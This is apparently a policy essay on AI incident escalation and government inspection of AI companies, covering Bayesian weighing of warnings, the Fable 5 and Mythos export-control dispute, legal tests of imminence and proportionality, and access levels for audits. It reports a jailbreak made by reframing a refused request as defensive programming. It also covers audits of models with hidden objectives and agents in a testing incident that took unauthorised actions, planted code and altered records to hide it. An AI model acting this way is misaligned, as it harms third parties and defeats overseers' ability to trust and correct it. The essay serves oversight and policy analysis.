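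It did find four habits of rule-writing that make existing regimes miss serious events. One is requiring confirmed harm even when the danger can be detected earlier. On the researchers' reading, California's frontier AI law counts a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which the robbed company is badly placed to see. Another is judging each incident alone. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which would have been rated as moderate harm. European financial rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

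Some thresholds also can't be applied quickly. One test in the EU's AI Act is whether an incident infringed legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer can't determine from a log. California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear enough but would miss a breach that did real harm to 10,000 people. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend testing thresholds on realistic cases beforehand to find the ones staff can't apply under pressure.

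The remaining habit is to look for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people at the time, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event marks the point at which such a problem becomes an emergency. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal level and reacting when it changes abnormally, as banks do to detect fraud.

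In the water example, a rule that requires confirmed harm would trigger no action, because no password has worked. Under a rule that assesses each utility separately, the case would count as two ordinary failed intrusions. The eight criteria would link the intrusions through the shared AI company and probably lead to an alert for a near miss. If the agents had escaped the company's control, though, the case would go straight to escalation. An official can determine which classification is right only from the company's logs, and so may need the inspection to finish classifying the warning that is supposed to justify it.

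### What one report is worth

That official has to act before the classification is certain, so it helps to quantify the uncertainty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows that a rare danger can still be unlikely after a single alarm.

Suppose the chance that the company's agents are carrying out an attack that could reach the water controls is 1 in 1,000 before anyone reports anything. If there is such an attack, the first utility will report it 90% of the time. If there isn't, a report pointing to the company will still arrive 5% of the time, because of a misread log, an unannounced security test or a forged address. These are invented figures. In 100,000 situations of this kind, 100 attacks would be real and would produce 90 reports, while the other 99,900 would produce 4,995 false ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 reports would be true:

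P(attack | report) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%

A second report is easier to add using odds. Each report is 18 times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't (0.9 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18. The odds of an attack are 1 to 999 before any report, 18 to 999 after one, and 324 to 999 after two, which is a probability of about 24%. A third report would raise the probability to about 85%.

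The second multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that whatever caused a false alarm at one utility would not also cause one at the other. Suppose both utilities buy monitoring from the same security firm, which has wrongly labelled some addresses as belonging to the AI company. If the second utility just passes on the firm's alert, its report would have followed the first whether or not there was an attack, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 1.8%. If the second utility does some checking of its own but still repeats a false alarm half the time, its report is only 1.8 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, and the probability rises to about 3%.

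| What the official has | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| No report | 0.1% |
| One report | 1.8% |
| Two independent reports | 24% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 1.8% |
| Two reports, with half of false alarms repeated | 3.1% |

An official who mistakes the copied reports for independent ones will think the danger about 14 times as likely as it is. This mistake is easy to make. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the general who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes how a journalist at The Economist quoted Warner accurately, and the quotation then spread on social media without its context. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System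 Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, listed the breach as reported and linked it to a US export ban.

An official who knew of the testing gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had found weaknesses within hours in an arranged test, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. A senator, a respected journalist and an international organisation's database could have been counted as three sources, but all of them were repeating one private conversation.

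The quickest way to strengthen a warning may be to check it thoroughly rather than wait for another. If someone at the first utility cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% by checking the raw records, that report would raise the probability to about 15%. After the FBI's December warning about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, an official might reasonably raise the starting figure to 1 in 100, and two independent reports would then bring the probability to about 77%. The official should not also count the FBI's warning as a third report. If that warning drew on the same two utilities, it should not have raised the starting figure either.

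This arithmetic is unreliable when someone fakes a warning deliberately, because a 5% false-alarm rate covers only accidents. An attacker who knows that two reports will bring in the inspectors could send both. The official should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as matching records from the utility, its internet provider and the AI company's host.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

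Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026, to a small group of companies that could use its unusual skill at finding software flaws to repair their own systems. On June 9 it released two new versions built on the same underlying model: Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and that the government had not objected.

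Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a fight over military use of Anthropic's models that ended with the Pentagon labelling the company a supply chain risk. It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

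Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then got around Fable's safeguards. After the model refused a security request, they rephrased it as ordinary defensive programming work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

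The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even an employee in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary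 Howard Lutnick that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. That night, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It argued that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a rule requiring withdrawal over a narrow jailbreak would stop every frontier release. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

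David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made most of the government's case. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, a partner trusted by both sides had reported the bypass, and Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought it odd that Anthropic called a route to Mythos minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. Another official called the controls "a last resort", according to a Politico quote in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

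Officials may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the bypass. If the suspicion was well founded, it could justify much more than the Amazon report did, but the public has no way to judge it.

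Anthropic had shown the unpublished report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the tests used known flaws and others the researchers had planted, and that defenders need a model to do this work every day. Her opinion may have had less influence in Washington than her expertise deserved. Fortune (2026) repeats an unnamed source's remark that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

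Within days, more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* names Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as the leader of the effort. The signatories said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order would weaken defenders while adversaries caught up. They were well qualified, and many used competing models in their work, so their signatures were good evidence about AI models in general. But Moussouris, who also signed, said that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so the letter was very little evidence about this bypass.

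Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company's first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and that further fixes followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

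On June 26 Lutnick let listed partners use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was available to the public again the next day. According to DW, the conditions included reporting malicious activity to the government, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions.

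### How good the warning was

Amazon was a good source for the warning because its researchers could test the model directly and it stood to lose money if its report damaged Anthropic. Anthropic later confirmed that the bypass was real. The number of warnings is less clear. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the five other callers had each found a bypass, their calls strongly supported Amazon's warning, but if they had heard about Amazon's bypass, the government still had only one signal.

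The weak part was the inference from the bypass to the danger. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. A demonstration that weak models can produce would look much the same whether the bypass unlocked Fable's most dangerous abilities or only its everyday ones. In the terms of the Bayes example, it multiplies the odds by close to 1.

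Anthropic could still be wrong, because the Amazon team had used easy flaws, and the same technique might have worked on hard ones that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no such ability, but it was judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials could have checked this by trying the technique on a difficult target under controlled conditions. A US official told Axios that the government did run its own tests, but did not say whether they came before the order or what the results were.

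The deadline would have made more sense if there had been signs of an attack under way. Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and none of the officials' published remarks identified an attack that had used this jailbreak. A search of Anthropic's logs might have shown whether anyone else was using the technique, since the company was keeping Fable's customer data for 30 days and the model had been public for only three. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention officials asking for such a search.

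A bypass that exposed routine defensive work would not have triggered immediate escalation under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, because it involved no weapons help, stolen weights or loss of control, though it might have warranted an alert. Anthropic has since drafted its own severity scale. The first step is to assess how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and the assessment ends there if the jailbreak adds nothing. In one example, a jailbroken model finds a well-known flaw called Log4Shell. Anthropic treats this as serious in 2021, when it assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but scores it zero today because every scanner can. The principle is sensible, though Anthropic wrote it after a dispute in which the principle helps the company's case. CNAS, which had no product at stake, also asks whether the unlocked ability is already available elsewhere, and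 wants officials to reproduce a jailbreak and try it on other models before choosing a response.

The government can fairly answer that it did not have all this on the Friday afternoon. It had a credible report about a publicly available model whose maker had called its abilities too dangerous for general release, and an operator that would not take it down. An attack on a bank or power grid might have been irreversible, unlike a short halt. That is a good argument for demanding answers the same day, but a weaker one for setting a 90-minute deadline without giving details, because the operator can't correct a mistake in evidence it hasn't seen. Anthropic was able to say by that night that other models could find the same flaws, so the government could probably have made at least a rough comparison before it sent the letter.

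On the public evidence, the Amazon report was credible enough to justify urgent testing and a search of Anthropic's logs, but it did not show that large-scale harm was imminent. Secret evidence, particularly about Chinese access, or proof of bad faith could change that assessment. According to CyberScoop, Warner came close to alleging bad faith when he asked whether the order was motivated by security or by hostility to Anthropic.

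## Weighing the operator's objection against the danger

The US government's 90-minute deadline for Anthropic makes sense only if the danger was imminent, and lawyers use "imminent" in two ways that can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two meanings of "imminent"

In the older sense of the word, a harm is imminent if it will happen soon. O’Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks*, calls this the traditional understanding but notes that there is no common definition. In the other sense, a harm is imminent if the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm itself is months away. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”—Part II* describes the first as the imminence of an attack and the second as the immediate necessity of defending against it.

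Suppose a thief has been copying a model's weights out of a data centre in small pieces, and the last piece will leave tonight. The thief then needs four months to remove the safeguards and prepare an attack on a power grid. If "imminent" means close in time, this harm isn't imminent and an official should use the ordinary procedure, but the copy will be gone before a court order arrives, and nobody can recall it. The situation is already an emergency tonight if "imminent" means that the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

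The water example leads to the opposite conclusion. An intruder could guess the right password in the next minute, so the harm is close in time. But the utilities can still disconnect the control interface, so tonight is not the last chance to prevent the harm unless they don't disconnect it.

The most famous statement on imminence comes from a dispute over a ship. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, which was carrying recruits and supplies to Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of Webster's wording is about time, but "no choice of means" is about alternatives. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, considers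 that the case was really about necessity, the plea that an extreme situation excuses a state for breaking an international obligation.

Under the Commission's modern version of that plea, a state must face a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest and have no other way to protect it. Imminent normally means near, but in a case about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is established to be certain and inevitable. Hungary, which had abandoned the project, still lost, partly because it could have dealt with the problems in other ways. In an earlier example, Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas in 1893 because it feared that unrestricted hunting would exterminate the seals. It justified the ban by pointing to the approaching hunting season, when the damage would start.

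Governments have also used the last-chance test to justify wars, which has damaged its reputation. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have relied on it, against 120 in the Non-Aligned Movement that reject it. The post also shows how easily supporters can loosen the test. In 2022 Michael Schmitt, one of the test's main supporters, required that the enemy already be capable of the attack. Writing about Israel's strikes on Iran in 2025, he accepted a likelihood that Iran would become capable in the near term, which could mean a week or a year.

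The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) takes the opposing view that fixating on timing would force a state to wait until it could no longer defend itself. Its version of the test requires an attack or something equivalent, alternatives that have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence that action is needed now. The government must also explain its reasons publicly. In *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Hayward (2017) looks for the last window to act by examining how cyber weapons are developed and launched, which is closer to the problem of stolen weights.

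A mistaken inspection does much less damage than a mistaken airstrike, so the last-chance test is acceptable here even if it is too loose for war. But an official who relies on it should name the event that would end the chance to inspect, say when it will happen, and show that the ordinary procedure would take longer. For example, it would be enough to show that a transfer finishes at midnight and a warrant takes two days, but not that the models get more dangerous every month, since that would be equally true of any month.

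### How large the harm must be

A U.S. House bill and a California law give almost the same figures for a catastrophe. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". *California SB 53* (2025), already in force, requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

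| | FRONTIER Act bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage in one incident | More than $1 billion, excluding a fall in the value of shares | More than $1 billion, with no such exclusion |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
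| Theft of weights | Reportable whatever follows | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Both texts also cover a model that escapes control, or that carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

The number 50 has no special scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find the final figure consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. They also describe a European code of practice that sorts incidents by type, allowing two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical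 infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A rule based on incident type is easier to apply on the first night, when nobody can count the victims.

The House bill's definition of imminence has a more serious problem because, read literally, it doesn't require the harm to be near. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on this scale, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years presents a risk today, so it would meet the definition. A court might read the words more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by also requiring that ordinary procedure would come too late to prevent the harm.

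In the water example, a dangerous change in chlorine dosing could seriously injure more than 50 of the 400,000 people supplied. Either text might cover this, depending on facts in the company's logs. An attack by agents acting on their own would fit both definitions. If a customer directed every step, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, because its weapons provision doesn't include cyber weapons. The House bill might still apply if the model had supplied help that was not publicly available.

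### Proportionality, step by step

A large and urgent danger doesn't justify every way of investigating it. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries ask four questions in sequence to decide whether a government may interfere with a right, and they reject a measure that fails any one of them.

The first question is whether the aim is legitimate. Protecting a city's water plainly is a legitimate aim, but punishing a company for a political quarrel is not, nor is learning how a company trains its models so that a government laboratory can copy them.

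The next requirement is suitability, meaning that the measure must be able to help. Searching the logs for connections to the two utilities meets this requirement because it could identify the account responsible. The inspector has no emergency reason to demand a week of tests on the model's hacking ability, since those tests could not identify the account.

Third, the measure must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive one would work as well. If the company can run the log search itself while an inspector watches, the inspector doesn't need a copy of the logs. The plea of necessity in international law is stricter, because the International Law Commission rules it out whenever another lawful method exists, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Its commentary mentions the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the ship to burn the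 remaining oil, but only after various other remedies had failed, and no state protested.

The last step is balancing, because even the least intrusive measure that works may do more harm than it is likely to prevent. If the only way to find the attacker were to read a month of everyone's conversations, an official could satisfy the first three steps and still have to forgo the search.

An opacity claim matters mostly at the third and fourth steps, where the operator can show that a narrower search would be enough or that the search would do more harm than the official supposes. The order against Fable 5 looks weakest at the third step, because searching Anthropic's logs would have been much less drastic than a withdrawal. However, the search would not have protected anyone if an attack was already under way.

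### Emergency searches in American law

US courts address similar questions under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. Three Supreme Court decisions are particularly relevant.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in for a routine check without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the tenant but made such warrants easier to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence that a particular building is dangerous if reasonable standards, such as the time since the last visit, justify inspecting the area. The Court also allowed prompt inspections without a warrant in emergencies, citing older cases on spoiled food, smallpox vaccination, quarantine and diseased cattle. It saw no emergency in this case, since the inspectors had made three trips to ask for consent. An official who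 spends two weeks negotiating with an AI company may also find it hard to claim an emergency.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a closely regulated industry, whose owners expect less privacy. It set three conditions for such searches: the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant.

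The closest parallel to inspecting an AI company's logs is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The majority thought providing this review would be a light burden. An officer could issue a subpoena without showing probable cause, the hotel could object, and an officer who feared that someone would alter the register could guard it until the hearing. The ruling did not affect searches in an emergency.

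The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated. It had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and found nothing inherent in running a hotel that posed a clear and significant risk to the public. A government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. But that argument would be weak unless a legislature already regulated the industry closely, and *Burger* would still require limits on what inspectors may do.

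*Patel* suggests a workable sequence for the water case. The official serves a subpoena for the sessions that contacted the two utilities, the company preserves its logs at once, and a judge hears any objection the same day. If the attacker is likely to get in before the hearing, the emergency exception should allow an immediate search of those sessions. The exception would not cover a general search of the company's records, and it expires with the emergency. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court let fire investigators stay in a burnt shop to find the cause of the fire, but required warrants for visits weeks later.

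An official also needs a statute that authorises the demand. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president subpoena information for national defence. The Biden administration used the Act to require safety test results from AI developers. Critics questioned whether that was legal, and governments had mostly used section 705 for industry surveys, so a company could plausibly challenge an urgent demand based on it. The U.S. House bill would create a clearer duty. The largest developers would have to give licensed private verifiers timely access to records, staff and systems, and could impose only security conditions narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General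 would have to sue to collect, so a court would hear the company's objection before it paid, but the fines could accumulate in the meantime.

### A rule for deciding when to inspect

Proportionality leaves the final balance to judgement. A simple formula can make that judgement easier to check. An official should inspect when

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody inspects, L is the size of the loss, r is the chance that the inspection averts it, and C is the cost of inspecting. C includes staff time and disruption, as well as the intrusion on users and the expected damage from leaks. The formula adapts a 1947 test for negligence by the American judge Learned Hand, under which a barge owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The House bill contains a related idea: it would judge a developer's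 safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both.

This example sets the loss, L, at $1 billion, the threshold in both American texts, and assumes that the inspection has a 30% chance of averting it. The probabilities below come from applying Bayes' rule to the water utilities' reports.

| What the official has | p | Highest cost the rule allows |
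|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.1% | $300,000 |
| One report | 1.8% | About $5 million |
| Two reports, with half of false alarms repeated | 3.1% | About $9 million |
| Two independent reports | 24% | About $73 million |

(The last figure uses the unrounded probability, 24.5%.)

One report easily justifies a supervised log search, but it doesn't justify opening the weights. The search might cost $50,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time, and it would intrude modestly on the customers whose sessions match. If opening the weights carried a 1% chance of a leak, and a leak would do $2 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $20 million.

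The official should apply the rule to what each further step adds. Even with two independent reports, the $20 million should be compared with the value that opening the weights adds to the log search, not with the full $73 million. If the log search already gives a 30% chance of averting the loss and opening the weights would raise it to 32%, the extra two percentage points are worth about $4.9 million, which is less than $20 million. The weights should stay closed until the official has searched the logs and either found no answer or found signs of a fault in the model itself.

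These figures overstate the case for inspection because the 1.8% is the probability of a real attack, and most attacks would not cause a billion-dollar loss. If one in ten would, the allowance falls to about $500,000 after one report and $7 million after two. Disconnecting the pumps' control interface would lower it further by leaving less harm for an inspection to prevent. The log search still passes after one report unless the remaining danger is very small.

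The rule also shows why the statutory thresholds suit halts better than inspections. With two independent reports of a possible $10 million loss, the rule would allow an inspection costing up to about $730,000, which is plenty for a log search. An official who had to predict 50 casualties before inspecting anything would forgo many worthwhile inspections.

### Objections to the rule

Tiny probabilities of enormous losses can justify almost anything. Suppose an anonymous email claims that a company's model is about to kill all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the loss is $80 quadrillion. An official might give the email one chance in a billion of being true, and an inspection one chance in ten of helping. The rule would then justify an inspection costing up to $8 million, which is more than it allows for an honest report from a water utility.

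Nobody can estimate a probability of one in a billion from an email, so an expected loss based on such an estimate is an invented number multiplied by a huge one. Vast losses can also appear on both sides, because an inspection that leaked a dangerous model might contribute to a catastrophe too. The practical remedy is to require a credible signal before calculating the expected loss. The International Law Commission takes a similar approach to necessity. A state must establish the peril objectively on the evidence reasonably available at the time, though some uncertainty about the future is acceptable. However, a rule of this kind will miss a real catastrophe that gives no checkable warning.

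The first row of the table is another reason for that requirement. The rule allows $300,000 even with no report, which is enough to search an AI company's logs without any suspicion. Routine checks may be a good idea, but they need standards set in advance, as in *Camara*, rather than an emergency power.

A different objection is that rights don't reduce to money. A user's confession to a chatbot about an affair has no market price, and an official under pressure will be tempted to count it as zero. This objection is largely correct, so the proportionality steps should come before the arithmetic. A legislature can also forbid some measures regardless of the result, such as reading the conversations of people with no connection to the incident. The formula can then help officials choose among the remaining measures.

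The formula also does not account for who bears the losses from an inspection, which may fall mostly on an innocent company while the public gets the benefit. International law offers a partial remedy. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to compensate those it harmed, and Hungary accepted that duty in the Danube case. Compensating operators after a false alarm would be fairer to them and would give officials a reason to estimate C honestly.

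If 1.8% of reports are correct, an official who acts on every report will make about 55 fruitless inspections for each real attack found. Under the assumptions above, finding a real attack is worth $300 million (a 30% chance of averting a $1 billion loss), so making all 56 inspections is worthwhile at $1 million each but not at $10 million each.

But operators who have sat through a dozen pointless inspections may send a lawyer instead of an engineer, or stop keeping logs the law doesn't require. If this halves r, it also halves the value of every later inspection. This is probably the strongest objection to frequent inspections. An official should count that damage in C, and it is another reason to check the raw records behind a report before calling the company.

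### Who has to prove what

The party that wants to override an objection should normally have to justify doing so. Webster put the burden on Britain in the Caroline dispute, and the International Court of Justice has held that a state pleading necessity cannot be the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. The House bill would apply the same principle to emergency orders by requiring the Commerce Secretary to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.

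The decision rule can be rearranged to show how much proof to require. Inspection is justified if p is greater than C / (L × r), which is about 6.7% for the $20 million inspection of the weights. The usual standard in American civil cases, that a claim is more likely true than not, would block this inspection until the probability passed 50%. A statute's wording can have a similar effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's "foreseeable and material risk" with New York's proposed RAISE Act, which set a narrower standard for liability under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York's standard may be reasonable for assigning liability after harm occurs, but it is too demanding for deciding whether to inspect.

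The operator should have to prove the facts behind its confidentiality claim, because it knows them. An official can't show that a log contains no trade secrets without seeing the log. The operator can identify the entries that contain trade secrets, explain the harm that disclosing them would cause and propose a way to avoid it, so merely stating that the logs are confidential should not be enough.

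A refusal is evidence of guilt only if guilty operators refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose 80% of companies with something to hide would refuse to open their weights, and so would 40% of those with nothing to hide. A refusal then doubles the odds that a company has something to hide, raising a probability of 1.8% to 3.5%. A refusal is not evidence of guilt if company lawyers turn down every such request as a matter of policy.

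A refusal of a very narrow request is more informative. Few innocent companies would object to running a ten-minute search themselves while an inspector watched, once they had confirmed who the inspector was. If 60% of companies with something to hide would refuse that, and only 6% of the others, a refusal multiplies the odds by ten and raises a probability of 1.8% to about 15%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example still suggests asking for the smallest useful thing first, because even a refusal is informative.

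The law has good reason to give a refusal less weight than a probability calculation would. In *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), the Supreme Court said that a refusal to cooperate does not by itself give police grounds to detain someone. If refusing a search could justify the search, the right to refuse would be worthless. An official may therefore consider a refusal when deciding which companies to investigate first, but should justify any compulsory inspection with evidence that existed before the refusal.

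Once a judge has heard the company's objection and upheld a narrow order, continued refusal becomes an offence in its own right, and the official can seek a penalty without guessing at the company's motives. The water supply remains in danger in the meantime. If nobody can find out which account is responsible, the official may have to consider suspending all of the company's agents that can reach outside networks, and most companies would prefer the log search to that.

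## Forms of inspection, from least to most invasive

An official who decides to inspect an AI company has to choose what access to ask for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence at a time when outside auditors of the leading private models mostly got black-box access, and concluded that it was too little. With black-box access, testers have to guess which of a model's many possible inputs matter, so they can easily miss a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the fault. The paper argued that auditors should have white-box access, as well as "outside-the-box" access to source code, documentation, training data and the company's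 own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for any informative audit, because this access produces evidence about the actual system with fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

Researchers have since tried to answer that question by experiment. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team looks for it with limited access. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that tools for reading a model's internal activity could recover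 such an objective, while asking the model about it never worked. These results seemed to favour deep access, but results from later games have been less clear.

An inspector has eight main forms to choose from. The times below are rough estimates for one incident at a cooperative company.

| Form | What it exposes | Rough time | Urgent question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | Nothing yet | Minutes to an hour | None, but every later form depends on it |
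| Documents and test results | The company's own account of its system | Hours | Which version was running, and did the company know of the fault? |
| Staff interviews | Whatever employees know and will say | Hours | Where is the record, and who can stop the agents? |
| Selected logs | Matching accounts, times and commands | Hours | Which account is responsible, and who else is at risk? |
| Black-box queries | The model's behaviour, but no customer's data | Hours to days | Will the system do it again? |
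| Transcripts read on the premises | Whole sessions, including customers' words | Hours for one session, days for many | Did a person order it? |
| White-box tests | Weights and internal activity | Days to weeks | Does the model's internal activity contradict what it wrote? |
| Retraining and training data | An altered copy of the model, and training secrets | Days to months | Does the model have a hidden ability, or did someone plant the behaviour? |

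The order is approximate because it depends on whose interests are at stake. Black-box queries intrude less on users than log searches do, but a company may object more to the queries.

### Preserving evidence

The operator can preserve the relevant records without showing an inspector anything, by copying them and keeping the copies sealed until someone has a reason to open them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to secure its own systems in this way in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges with open internet access. On the morning of July 28, the institute's monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated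 the machines. They spent hours and days more reviewing all the runs and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, the earliest three days before the alert.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An inspector who copied the public page after that would have had a misleading record. AISI later worked with GitHub, the site hosting the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. Removal protects the public but destroys evidence unless someone has copied it first.

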